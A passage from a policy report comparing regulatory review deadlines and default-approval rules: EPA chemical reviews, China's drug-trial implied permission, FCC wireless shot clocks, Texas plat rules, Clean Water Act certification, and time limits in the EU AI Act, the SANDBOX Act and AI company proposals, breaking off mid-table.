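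Money and staffing may not be the only problems. In January 2025 GAO recommended that the EPA systematically measure and manage the programme's performance. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reported that the auditors had sided with manufacturers by blaming the lack of a standardised review process, while the EPA blamed staffing and resources. The agency had drafted an improvement plan in the summer of 2024, but according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed*, it had not consulted manufacturers or worked out what resources the plan would need. The manufacturers' views come from interviews with 19 companies, and Bergeson and Hutton note that this sample does not support general conclusions.

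Industry complains that Congress promised an answer in 90 days and that missing the date drives innovation and manufacturing abroad. The environmental argument for the 2016 change is that the old law allowed people to be exposed to chemicals whose risks no official had assessed. Both concerns surfaced inside the EPA when staff complained to the agency's inspector general that managers were putting the 90-day deadline ahead of possible safety risks, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*. The audit that followed, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), focused on incomplete guidance and inconsistent decisions. The trade association and a group representing the whistleblowers accepted many of its findings but disagreed about who was at fault.

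The complaints suggest that a deadline can put pressure on reviewers even when nothing can proceed without their approval. The time limit remained in the statute, companies complained about every late case, and auditors published the figures. If managers hurried the work for those reasons, requiring affirmative approval had not removed the temptation to cut corners.

### China's switch to implied permission

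China moved in the opposite direction after a large backlog built up under its approval requirement. Until 2018, a company needed the regulator's express permission to start a drug trial. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2014 the agency received 8,868 new applications of all kinds and completed 5,261, with 18,597 still waiting. The agency had about 70 reviewers, and approval for a trial took around 500 days.

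The government started a broad reform in August 2015. It raised application fees to pay for more reviewers, who numbered about 800 by 2018. It also published the criteria for reviews, gave valuable drugs priority and increased the penalties for falsified data. Companies had to check their own trial data in 1,622 applications (Su, Liu and colleagues, *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*, 2022). According to an official summary, CCFDIE's *The 2018 Drug Review Annual Report released* (2019), the number of pending applications fell from nearly 22,000 in September 2015 to 3,440 at the end of 2018, even though applications needing technical review rose by 47% in 2018.

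The default changed near the end of this process. The regulator proposed the change in May 2017, and Fierce Biotech's *China's FDA to shift to U.S.-style clinical trial application process* compared it with the American system. The idea became national policy that autumn, according to Covington's *Chinese Government Initiates Significant Drug and Device Regulatory Reforms* (2017), and a notice put it into effect in July 2018. The law firm Han Kun (2022) cites Article 19 of the drug law, as revised in 2019, as its legal basis. A sponsor may now start a trial if the regulator has not objected or raised a question within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks.

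The table shows how approval times changed:

| Applications | Effect of silence | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials, 2011–2014 | Trial waits | About 500 days |
| Priority reviews, submitted in 2016 | Trial waits | 305 days |
| Priority reviews, submitted in 2017 | Trial waits | 176 days |
| Drug trials under the new rule, to June 2019 | Trial may start | 40 working days (8 weeks) |
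| Drug trials, 2021 | Trial may start | Under 100 days |
| Drug trials on the 60-day route, by 2025 | Trial may start | About 50 working days (10 weeks) |

The figures for 2011–2014 and 2021 come from Jia and colleagues. Those for priority reviews, which include some applications to sell drugs, come from Davidson, Messmer and Wang (2018), in *China Regulatory Reform*. Clarivate took the 2019 figure, based on 744 approvals, from a talk by Xiaoyuan Chen of Tsinghua University. The last row is the regulator's estimate, in CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025).

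Much of the improvement came before July 2018, so the new default cannot have caused it. The size of that early gain is uncertain because Davidson and colleagues published in May 2018, when the slowest applications from 2017 might still have been under review, and leaving those out would make the 2017 average look too good. But Su and colleagues also date the end of the backlog to 2017, under the old rule.

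Applications to sell drugs provide a rough check, because they still need express approval. Su and colleagues found that their median approval time fell by about half, from 31.5 months for drugs approved in 2014–2016 to 15.4 months for those approved in 2017–2021. For drugs from overseas, *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* found a smaller fall of about 20%, from 532 days in 2010–2017 to 427 in 2018–2025. Trial approvals became more than 80% faster. The new default may explain part of the difference, but trial applications are also smaller than sales applications, so extra reviewers could have cleared them more quickly under either rule. The 2018 notice also shortened the time limit from 90 days to 60, according to *Advanced therapy medicinal products in China*.

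China adopted the 60-day default only once it had enough reviewers to meet the deadline, and that order probably mattered. In 2015, when the agency had 70 reviewers and more than 18,000 applications waiting, the same default would have let many trials start without review or led the agency to send out thousands of questions. The default cannot clear a trial before day 60, so the 2019 average of 40 working days means that many sponsors received an answer before it applied.

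Reviews may have slowed since then, from an average of 40 working days to about 50. Annual trial registrations doubled between 2020 and 2025, to 5,215, according to Yicai's *China’s Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (2026). An average so close to the limit suggests that reviewers now use most of the time they have, much as FDA reviewers work up to their goal dates. Some drugs still get through review faster. In *Around the Globe*, Xiao, who works for the drug company Eli Lilly, gives a median of 30 working days for innovative drugs in 2023.

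### What happened to the trials

A trial that the regulator allows by not responding also needs an ethics committee's approval, according to the guide to Chinese rules by the US research institute NIAID, and hospitals still have to recruit patients. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* reports that 56.3% of new-drug trials began recruiting within six months in 2023, up from 51.4% in 2021. For the other 44%, getting to recruitment took longer than the regulator's whole review.

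Official reports give a shorter average time from approval to recruitment, 3.3 months in 2022, down from 3.8 in 2021, according to Tigermed's *Annual Report on the Current Status of Clinical Trials*. That average covers only trials that began recruiting in the year they were approved, so it omits many slow ones.

Faster approval seems to have encouraged companies to propose more trials. Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drugs and found that where approval times had fallen by 227 days more, trial applications rose by an extra 51% to 68% in 2018–2021, depending on the statistical controls. The share of approved applications that led to a registered trial rose from 61% to 79%, which is evidence that companies were not merely filing paperwork. But the study measured the fall in approval times between 2012–2014 and 2015–2017, when sponsors still needed express permission, so it provides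 little evidence about the effect of the default.

Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, attribute China's growth in drug trials mainly to a different reform, the expansion of public insurance coverage for new drugs. They attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to it and a minor role to other government policies. Jia and colleagues had tested for an insurance effect and found no significant link between faster approval and the number of drugs that insurance covered in each category. The two studies are hard to reconcile, but neither gives much reason to think the 60-day rule caused the growth.

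The evidence on safety is much weaker. Both studies measured how many trials companies ran and how novel the drugs were, but not injuries to volunteers. In 2018, when the rule changed halfway through the year, the regulator completed 1,094 reviews of trial applications and approved 947 (87%), not far from the 91% that the FDA cleared within 30 days. That makes it unlikely that the regulator let many applications through without reviewing them, but it does not show whether reviewers caught the dangerous trials.

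There is also little sign so far that reviewers objected reflexively, although the rule makes this easy because a question is enough to prevent automatic permission. *Advanced therapy medicinal products in China* reports that rejections of cell and gene therapies fell markedly, and attributes the fall to meetings between companies and reviewers before filing. The regulator began to encourage these meetings in 2018, the same year it changed the default.

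### The 30-day route

China has since added a faster route for selected drugs, beginning with pilots in 2024. The Shanghai Medical Products Administration described the city's version. To join, a company needed at least three earlier approvals for trials of innovative drugs, and it had to agree a risk-management plan with the lead investigator and the ethics committee before filing. The city had five working days to confirm that a project could join. A company that heard nothing in that time was left out of the pilot but could still use the slower, ordinary route.

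The national scheme followed in 2025. According to CCFDIE, eligible categories include drugs with special state support, some for children or rare diseases, and trials that are part of a global programme. Companies must promise to enrol the first Chinese participant within 12 weeks of approval, so that reviewers do not rush for a sponsor who is not ready to start. The regulator says its safety standards are the same on both routes. In support, it describes the safeguards but gives no results from the pilots.

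China's regulator aims to decide within 30 working days, but the sponsor may not start just because that time has passed. Chambers' *Life Sciences 2026* advises applicants to wait for a notice of the decision. Under the 2025 draft, as the consultancy Cisema summarises it, an application still undecided at that deadline moves automatically to the 60-day route, where the sponsor may start if the regulator does not respond. A Chinese reviewer who still has doubts near the first deadline can therefore keep working past it without allowing the trial by default, which an FDA reviewer on day 29 cannot do, and the sponsor still has a date after which it can start.

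## Court cases and permit records: how agencies and applicants respond to shot clocks

US federal law sets two deadlines for local permits for mobile-phone equipment. If a city misses the deadline for an ordinary site, the company has to sue for its permit, but if the request is for a minor change to an existing site, the law treats it as granted. Companies and cities have fought over both deadlines in court, so their tactics are on the public record, unlike most dealings between drug sponsors and the FDA.

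### Two clocks for phone equipment

A 1996 law required local governments to decide on ordinary wireless sites "within a reasonable period of time" and gave companies 30 days to sue over a failure to act. In 2009 the FCC set limits of 90 days for equipment on an existing structure and 150 days for anything else. Its 2018 order (Federal Register, 2018) added shorter limits for small antennas. If a city misses one of these limits, the FCC presumes the delay is unreasonable, but the city can try to persuade a judge otherwise.

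Congress went further in 2012 for minor changes, such as replacing an antenna on an existing tower. Under the Spectrum Act, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a request that does not substantially change the structure's dimensions. The statute set no deadline, so the FCC set one of 60 days in a 2014 order, reasoning that a city could otherwise deny a request by not acting on it.

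| Request | Limit | City must report missing items by | Effect of that notice | If the city stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small antenna, existing structure | 60 days | Day 10 | Clock restarts at zero | Company may sue |
| Small antenna, new structure | 90 days | Day 10 | Clock restarts at zero | Company may sue |
| Larger equipment, existing structure | 90 days | Day 30 | Clock pauses | Company may sue |
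| Larger equipment, new structure | 150 days | Day 30 | Clock pauses | Company may sue |
| Minor change to an existing site | 60 days | Day 30 | Clock pauses | Request counts as granted once the company gives written notice |

The restart for small antennas gives cities more time to decide. If a city reports a missing document on day 10 and the company supplies it on day 30, the city has until day 90 to decide on an antenna for an existing structure. With a pause instead of a restart, the deadline would be day 80. The FCC allowed the restart because the new limits were short and because it wanted companies to send complete applications on the first day.

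The practical difference between the two remedies is who has to go to court. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that a company must seek an injunction if the city misses the deadline on its application for an ordinary site. Under a deemed grant, the city would have to sue to stop construction.

In 2018 the FCC decided against deemed grants for ordinary sites because it thought its new clocks would deal with the same delays and that court review was more flexible for cities. A city that receives a huge batch of applications can explain this to a judge, whereas a deemed grant would take effect regardless. The FCC expected fewer lawsuits because it assumed that a city that had missed a deadline would issue the permits once the company pointed this out. If the city still held back, the company should win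 quickly in court, since the city had only needed to decide "one way or the other" in time. A written refusal counts as a decision and so meets the deadline, though federal law requires substantial evidence for it.

A coalition of cities and special districts objected that deadlines for wireless applications would push homeowners and small developers back in the queue. Gersen and O'Connell's account of deadlines would predict this effect. The FCC replied that permit offices had become more efficient since 2009 and would still have time for other applications. That may be true of large cities, but it is less likely to be true of a town where one planner handles every application.

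### What the courts allowed

The Texas cities of Arlington and San Antonio argued that the FCC had no power to set deadlines for local governments. They lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three, which left the 90-day and 150-day clocks in place. According to Willamette Law Online's *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court held that judges must defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute even when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own authority.

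The Court abandoned that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but said it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on it. The existing clocks are therefore fairly secure, but an agency that adopted a new and stronger remedy would have to persuade judges without that deference.

Local governments led by Montgomery County, Maryland, challenged the deemed grant for minor changes, arguing that it forced them to issue permits against their will and so violated the Tenth Amendment's limits on federal power over the states. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Montgomery County v. Federal Communications Commission* (2015) because the rule does not require a local government to do anything. If the local government does not respond in time, federal law grants the request, and a company that wants official confirmation can ask a court for it.

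The decision also shows why a default-to-proceed rule was relatively safe here. Congress had already required cities to approve qualifying requests, so a city only has to check whether a request qualifies. The FCC made most of that check numerical. On a tower away from a public road, for instance, new equipment may add up to 20 feet or 10% to the height, whichever is greater. A deemed grant lets the company skip the check of these measurements, but the company must still follow building and safety codes and make sure the tower is structurally sound.

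The local governments also warned that cities would become wary of approving new structures if federal law overrode the conditions on earlier approvals. Some cities had allowed a structure only on condition that nobody enlarged it later. The court dismissed the warning as a policy argument, which it was, but reviewers could plausibly respond to any default this way, because a reviewer who expects to lose control of the later steps has more reason to refuse the first one.

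In *City of Portland*, local governments challenged the 2018 order's clocks as too strict, while wireless companies objected to the lack of deemed grants. The court upheld the clocks, stressing that they "only create presumptions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). The court also accepted the FCC's explanation that shorter clocks would reduce delay enough without deemed grants. Federal judges have therefore accepted clocks both with and without deemed grants, and neither ruling depended on which works better.

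### Have the clocks made permits faster?

The FCC wrote in 2018 that the 2009 shot clocks seemed to have made permitting more efficient. It noted that many local governments already decided faster than the rules required, and that several states had set limits of 60 days or less. This is good evidence that local governments could meet a short deadline, but much weaker evidence that the deadline made them faster, since those that were already fast would have decided as quickly without one.

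In 2025 the FCC still lacked a clear answer on whether the clocks had sped up permits and reduced litigation, so it asked companies and cities in a notice of proposed rules. Its 2018 order makes a better test possible. From January 2019, the order set shorter limits for small antennas but left the 90-day and 150-day limits for larger equipment unchanged. A researcher could compare how permit times changed for each type of equipment in the same cities, which would remove the effect of anything that slowed or sped up a whole permit office. The researcher would also need to account for the order's cap on fees for small antennas and the large increase in applications to install them.

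In 2020, T-Mobile submitted 81 requests for minor changes in San Francisco, all under the 60-day deemed-grant rule. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *T-Mobile West LLC v. The City and County of San Francisco* (2021), the city had approved 47 of them when T-Mobile sued, but only 11 within 60 days. The remaining 34 requests were still pending.

San Francisco answered 14% of the requests on time, although silence meant approval, so a default-to-proceed deadline can fail to produce prompt decisions. The figures come from T-Mobile's own declaration and cover one city in the first year of the pandemic, so they don't show how the rule works nationally. The city kept reviewing at its own pace, and did so for 19 of the first 27 overdue requests even after T-Mobile had notified it that they counted as granted. It also didn't refuse requests automatically,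 perhaps because it had so few grounds for refusal.

### Approvals that applicants hesitate to use

T-Mobile could in theory have started work as soon as it sent those notices, but it asked a court for actual permits instead. San Francisco argued that the company had suffered no harm because nothing stopped it from building. T-Mobile answered that it would be harmed if the city interfered with the work.

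The judge ruled that the deemed grants were as effective as ordinary ones and barred the city from penalising or obstructing T-Mobile's installations, but she did not order it to issue permits. Her decision came 150 days after the company's first batch of notices. For those requests, the 60-day default was followed by five more months of uncertainty about whether T-Mobile could safely rely on it.

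A large phone company can afford such a lawsuit. A housing developer in California faces a similar problem, with more money at stake in a single project. Under the state's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, a development permit counts as approved if the local government misses its deadline, but land-use lawyers have long said that builders rarely use this remedy.

This is partly because the statute does not treat a project as approved until the public has received the required notice. If the city has not given notice, the developer may, but must include a warning that the project will be approved unless the city acts within 60 days. The warning protects neighbours, who would otherwise lose their chance to object, but it also alerts the city to the deadline for refusing the project.

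The main clock also starts late. If a project is exempt from environmental review, the clock generally starts when the city decides that the exemption applies. If the project needs a full environmental report, the clock starts when the city certifies the report. A city can therefore postpone the deadline without missing it by being slow with either step.

A developer who gets past these obstacles still has to borrow money. An ordinary permit shows a bank what the city approved and on what conditions. With a silent approval, the bank has to work out whether the application was complete, whether the notice was adequate and when the clock started, and a neighbour who opposes the project may later dispute all three in court. The developer also needs building permits and inspections from the city it has just bypassed. Waiting another two months for a signed permit may well cost less than relying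 on a silent approval.

Applicants who hold back in this way act as de Graaf and Hoogstra's account of German permits would suggest. A court declaration can fix the problem, as it did for T-Mobile, but a rule could fix it more cheaply by requiring the reviewer or a neutral office to certify within a few days that the deadline has passed.

### Incomplete, ineligible or refused

A city that wants more time can dispute whether the clock has started. The FCC's 2018 order is meant to prevent this for ordinary sites, as the tower rule is for minor changes. If a city requires a preliminary review before it will accept an application, the clock starts when the company tries to submit it. Cities and companies can still meet voluntarily beforehand, which the FCC encouraged because it helps newcomers.

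The 2025 notice included questions about whether cities were requesting documents in several rounds, adding new items in later ones, and whether they reported gaps in applications just before the deadline. The questions suggest what companies had been complaining about, but they are not findings. Kelsey's repeated letters about thalidomide were a version of the same tactic.

A city can also argue that a request for a minor change doesn't qualify for the 60-day rule. Under the FCC's definition, a change is too large to qualify if it would defeat a structure's "concealment elements", such as the artificial branches on a tower built to look like a pine. Some local governments read this phrase to cover almost anything that made a tower less visible, including its position behind real trees. The FCC tried to narrow the definition in 2020, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the agency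 had changed the rule without the required public comment. The FCC proposed the narrower definition again in 2025.

This dispute has lasted because most of the eligibility test is numerical but the part about appearance is not. A reviewer that cannot refuse an eligible request will focus on the vaguest part of the definition when deciding whether a request is eligible.

In Texas, a plat (a map that divides a piece of land into lots) counts as approved if the city does not act on it within 30 days. This rule is decades old, but cities could ask developers to waive it until 2019, when the legislature banned such requests in House Bill 3167. The bill also extended the deadline to other development plans and required a city that refuses a plat to list every reason and cite the law behind each one. Once the developer responds, the city has 15 days to decide and may not raise new reasons.

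Many cities adapted by changing when an application counted as filed. Some accepted plats only on certain days of the month, timed to their planning commissions' meetings, and some did not count a plat as filed until staff had checked that it was complete. Others disapproved plats to stay within the time limit. In Austin, commission agendas began to include long lists of plats that staff recommended for disapproval, with the reasons attached. Such a disapproval was often a list of corrections, which the developer made before resubmitting.

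When a Texas city refuses a plat just to avoid automatic approval, it is making the reflex objection that theory predicts, but state law limits the resulting delay. Once the developer responds to the refusal, the city has 15 days to act on the response, and if it misses that deadline, the plat counts as approved. A trial on FDA hold, by contrast, stays stopped if the agency does not respond.

In 2023 the legislature revised the rules with House Bill 3699. Cities must now publish a complete list of the documents they require, and an application that contains everything on the list counts as complete. The bill also eased some of the pressure on cities by removing development plans other than plats from the 30-day rule and by letting planning commissions and councils delegate approvals to staff, who do not have to wait for a meeting.

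House Bill 14, passed the same year, added another remedy by letting a developer hire a qualified outside reviewer when a city is more than 15 days late with a development document. This deals with an understaffed office better than a deemed approval because someone still reviews the document. But the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, so the arrangement depends on professional standards and the city's right to check the work.

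The sequence of laws is evidence of what Texas legislators thought cities were doing, but not of how long plats took before and after each change. A city that refuses a plat on day 29 and approves it on day 70 would still comply with the 30-day rule.

### Withdraw and resubmit

A reviewer can also avoid a deadline with the applicant's help. Under the US Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal licence for a dam must ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, at most one year, it loses its right to object or impose conditions, and the federal agency can decide without it. Similarly, under the EU rule for drug trials, a country that does not respond loses its chance to disagree.

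States found that a year was often too short, so they asked applicants to withdraw their requests shortly before the deadline and resubmit them. Each new request started another year. Applicants usually agreed, because the state could otherwise refuse certification and block the licence.

The best-known case concerns dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. The power company PacifiCorp first asked both states for certification in 2006. In a 2010 settlement about the dams' future, the company and the states agreed to keep delaying the decision, and every year PacifiCorp sent a letter withdrawing and resubmitting its request. Meanwhile, the dams kept running on temporary yearly licences.

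The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and was not a party to the settlement, argued that the states had lost their rights years earlier. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that withdrawing and resubmitting the same request under an agreement to avoid the deadline did not restart the clock. The practice extended beyond the Klamath. The court noted that 27 of the 43 licence applications then before the federal energy regulator were waiting for a state's certification, and four of them had waited more than a decade.

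The case shows a weakness in any clock that relies on the applicant to enforce it. PacifiCorp had little reason to complain, since it could keep selling electricity while it waited. The delay hurt the tribe, which wanted a decision on the dams and had no power to demand one from the states. If a reviewer and an applicant both prefer delay, a third party needs the right to object.

The decision did not end the delays, because states could still keep their authority by denying requests. California's water board began to deny them "without prejudice", which let the applicant apply again. Two irrigation districts argued that such a denial was no different from failing to act. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the same appeals court disagreed, since a denial is a decision. Because of the clock, the state now refused requests instead of asking applicants to withdraw them, but applicants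 still had to start again.

Courts also have trouble telling whether a withdrawal was honest or meant to evade the deadline. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit overturned the energy regulator's findings that California had given up its rights over several other hydroelectric projects. The court found too little evidence that the state had arranged the withdrawals, since applicants might have withdrawn on their own to avoid a likely refusal. A rule that barred resubmission would block these applicants too. A better rule might count the time already used toward the new deadline unless the new application differs in substance.

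### Environmental reviews and the court petition

Congress chose a weaker remedy when it set deadlines for federal environmental reviews in 2023. An agency now has two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. If the agency is late, the project still cannot start, but its sponsor can ask a court to set a new schedule. The court normally gives the agency up to 90 more days, but must allow longer if the agency needs it to comply with the law.

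The agency can stay within these limits by extending the deadline after consulting the applicant, or by delaying the start of the clock. The two years start at the earliest of three events: the agency's decision that it needs a full statement, its notice that an application for a right of way is complete, and its public announcement that it intends to prepare the statement. The agency controls all three, so it can do much of the research before the clock starts. That may be sensible planning, but it makes the official length of a review a poor measure of how long the sponsor waited.

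Sponsors also have reasons not to use the remedy. Like drug companies, they will need the same officials' cooperation later, and they fear lawsuits from the project's opponents, who can ask a court to set aside a hasty or incomplete review. A sponsor may prefer to wait three years rather than two for a statement that will survive such a challenge.

In 2025 Congress let sponsors pay 125% of a review's expected cost to halve its deadline. Like drug review fees, the payment is meant to fund the faster review. It does not change what happens if the agency is late, so its effect depends on whether the agency can use the money to add staff.

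### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The FCC reopened the question of deemed grants for ordinary wireless sites in September 2025. It asked whether the existing clocks were preventing unreasonable delay and, if not, what legal basis it would have for a stronger remedy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for deemed grants under every wireless shot clock. For some changes that would improve public safety or make networks more resilient, it proposed automatic approval after 15 days without a response.

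The list of achievements that the FCC (2026) published in July included no final rule on local wireless permits, but it did include a new proposal for cables, which the agency had adopted for comment in June. According to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*, states and cities would have four months to act on an application, after which the FCC would presume that they had effectively prohibited the service. The agency thus returned to a presumption for cables while the question of deemed grants for wireless sites was still open.

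The telecommunications consultancy JSI gave 5 November 2026 as the deadline for the last round of comments on the cable proposal. In September, *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) described the two sides as "still miles apart". At the end of that month, the FCC voted to cut back its environmental reviews of wireless projects (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). This removes part of the review for the affected projects but does not change the city's shot clock.

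### Which responses belong to land-use law

Some of these problems are specific to building permits. Neighbours have a legal right to hear about a project that may affect their property, so they can challenge a silent approval given without public notice. Banks that lend against land want documents proving what its owner may build. Cities could object on constitutional grounds to the deemed grant for phone equipment because a federal agency had imposed it on them. A reviewer could not make that objection to a rule set by its own government or university.

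Disputes over when an application is complete would arise wherever the reviewer decides what to ask for. Refusals issued to beat the deadline, and agreements to withdraw and resubmit, would arise wherever a reviewer wants more time and the applicant has to deal with that reviewer again. Applicants outside land-use law would also hesitate to rely on a reviewer's silence as approval, but how much they hesitate would depend on who else has to trust that approval. A research team that needs only its own laboratory might start the day after the deadline, while one that needs an insurer or an outside computing company might have to wait for written confirmation.

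The 60-day rule for phone equipment would be the hardest to copy. Anyone with the plans can measure whether an antenna adds more than 20 feet to a tower, and a judge can check the answer years later. Reviewers of unfamiliar research have few such measurements, so many more of their cases would depend on questions like the one about concealment, where the parties can disagree for years about whether the fast route applies.

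## Time limits in AI laws, bills and company proposals

Review deadlines have begun to appear in laws and proposals for artificial intelligence. European Union law already includes one, a US Senate bill contains another, and OpenAI has asked for one that would cover its own models. All are too new to have a record like the FDA's, so the texts show what their drafters wanted but not whether the deadlines work.

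### Europe's 30-day rule for tests on real people

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will run. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the test and the plan "shall be understood to have been approved". But if a country's law does not provide for tacit approval, the company has to wait for permission.

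Suppose a company wants to try its hiring software on applicants in two countries and files the same plan in both on 1 March, but neither authority replies. In April the company can start in the country that recognises tacit approval, if it has met the other conditions, such as registering the test. In the other country it is still waiting, and Article 60 sets no deadline for the authority's decision. Article 60 also has no lead country, whereas under the EU's drug-trial rule the lead country's conclusion applies in any country that doesn't reply.

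The Act does not list the countries that recognise tacit approval, and even in a country that does, it may be unclear whether tacit approval covers AI tests. France, for example, has many exceptions, and a company would need to know whether AI tests fall under one of them. The original Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, so any experience with the rule is at most a few months old.

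Article 60 also doesn't define what counts as an answer. If a request for more information is enough, an authority can prevent tacit approval by sending a question on day 29, as China's drug regulator can. The 30-day provision doesn't limit the number of questions or specify what happens if the plan is incomplete. The European Commission has to set out in detail what a plan must contain, and a precise list would at least leave less room to argue about whether a plan is complete.

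Article 76 of the EU AI Act requires an authority that objects to give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge the objection. That duty applies to "an objection" under Article 60(4)(b), but the 30-day provision there mentions only an answer. An authority could argue that a question is an answer but not an objection, and so needs no reasons. If that reading is correct, asking a question is the easiest way for an authority to stop the clock and the hardest for the company to contest.

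The authority can suspend or end a test that has already begun, or require changes to it. It may do so after a serious incident or if it has other grounds to think the test breaks the Act's conditions, but not merely because it objects to the plan. An official who let a plan through unread and later found it too risky would have to show that the test breaches one of the conditions, and the approval condition would already count as met. An FDA official in the same position could impose a clinical hold for unreasonable risk. The company may run its test for six months and extend it by another six after giving notice, so it could test for a year because the authority did not respond within a month.

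The 30-day rule has no exception for police, migration or border-control systems. Companies testing those systems register them in a non-public part of the EU's database, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out about a test and complain. De Graaf and Hoogstra object that silent approval gives third parties no hearing, and their objection is therefore especially strong here. However, an authority's silence does not replace any ethics review that national or EU law requires.

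Most AI research falls outside the rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act excludes models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The university team that wants to train a deceptive model on its own computers would not need to file a plan. The EU's deadline therefore applies late in development, when the system exists and the main risk is to the people it is tested on.

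In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to extend Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys, whose existing testing rules still apply. For cars, trains and aircraft, it added *Article 60a*, which lets countries set up their own testing schemes. Under such a scheme, a company and the authority must agree on a plan before testing starts. Article 60a incorporates many of Article 60's conditions but leaves out the paragraph with the 30-day rule, so a company that hears nothing cannot start.

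The difference is easy to justify for self-driving cars, since a faulty one can kill someone on the first day of a test. But Article 60 covers some systems that can also do serious harm, including ones used in critical infrastructure. The drafters seem to have drawn the line by the product law that already governs each system, which is simpler to administer than judging how severe or reversible the harm would be.

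### A US bill on waiving federal rules

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules to test or sell AI products. It is named after regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under relaxed rules. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when the database AGORA collected its copy, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025).

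A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office's director would have 14 days to send a completed application to each agency whose rules were at issue. Each agency would have 90 days to approve or deny the application in writing and could request one 30-day extension. If an agency sent no decision by the deadline, the director "shall presume that the head of the applicable agency does not object" and could proceed.

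This is weaker than deemed approval. The director would still have to grant the waiver, and the bill sets no deadline for that. The waiver would take effect only once the company had signed an agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The director would have to provide the agreement within 45 days of the grant, and the company could sue if the director didn't, but the bill has no remedy if the agency head doesn't sign. So an agency that missed its deadline might still be able to hold up the waiver. The stated limits, including the extension, add up to 179 days.

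The agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency described in its decision. If the agency never wrote a decision, it described no risks for those terms to address, and the company could get a waiver with few conditions or none. Dutch law handles this better by attaching standard conditions to a silent approval.

The bill also makes objecting laborious. An agency that denies a waiver must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, why a partial approval or a change to the plan would not solve the problem, and what information the agency relied on. An agency that approves a waiver must still list the foreseeable risks in writing. An agency that does not respond has to write nothing, so silence would be the easiest course for a busy one. Agencies would find it hardest to estimate the likelihood of harm for new kinds of AI, and the bill, unlike the drug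 rule, does not let them object because they lack information.

The company could appeal even a well-argued denial to the director, who would have 60 days to decide and could approve the waiver over the agency's objection. The director could also file applications on the government's own initiative. If an agency recommended changes, the company would have 60 days to make them, and the agency would then have up to 60 days for a second review. The presumption of no objection refers only to the first deadline, so the bill leaves unclear what happens if the agency misses the second.

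Critics expected companies to exploit the default. The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) notes that the bill does not appear to limit how many applications a company can file or how many rules it can ask to have waived in each. It warns that company lawyers could send thousands of requests, and that any that an agency had no time to read would be approved by default. Agencies had just lost staff to deep government cuts. The article overstates how automatic the approval would be, because the director would still have to act. But the director's programme exists to encourage AI development, and if an agency had too many requests to read, the director would decide without its view. The agency that wrote a rule is likely to know most about why the rule exists.

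Cruz answers that outdated or inflexible federal rules hold developers back, and that the bill has safeguards against risks to health, public safety and consumers. Congress would also receive regular reports on the waivers. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the bill's supporters and notes that more than fifty countries have set up sandboxes to test new financial technology. It does not address mass applications.

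Those precedents are only partly reassuring. The committee describes Britain's 2016 programme as narrowly tailored to financial technology, so its regulator could become familiar with the few kinds of product it received. But the SANDBOX Act covers almost any federal agency rule and any product that uses AI even in part. Limiting each company's pending applications would address much of the critics' concern and keep the deadline.

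The bill could also affect research review indirectly. If an agency began requiring its approval for AI experiments, a company could apply to have that requirement waived, and the agency would have 90 days to defend it.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis proposed

People who run leading AI companies made three proposals within six weeks in the summer of 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the White House had just announced a voluntary 30-day review, reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) later that month. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. All three proposals concern the release of models, and they differ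 most on whether a reviewer can block a release.

| Proposal | Can anyone block a release? | Time limit on the review | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not the reviewer | To be set by law; no number given | Developer may release |
| Anthropic | Yes, a government agency, perhaps only through a court | None | Too little time for the evaluator is a violation |
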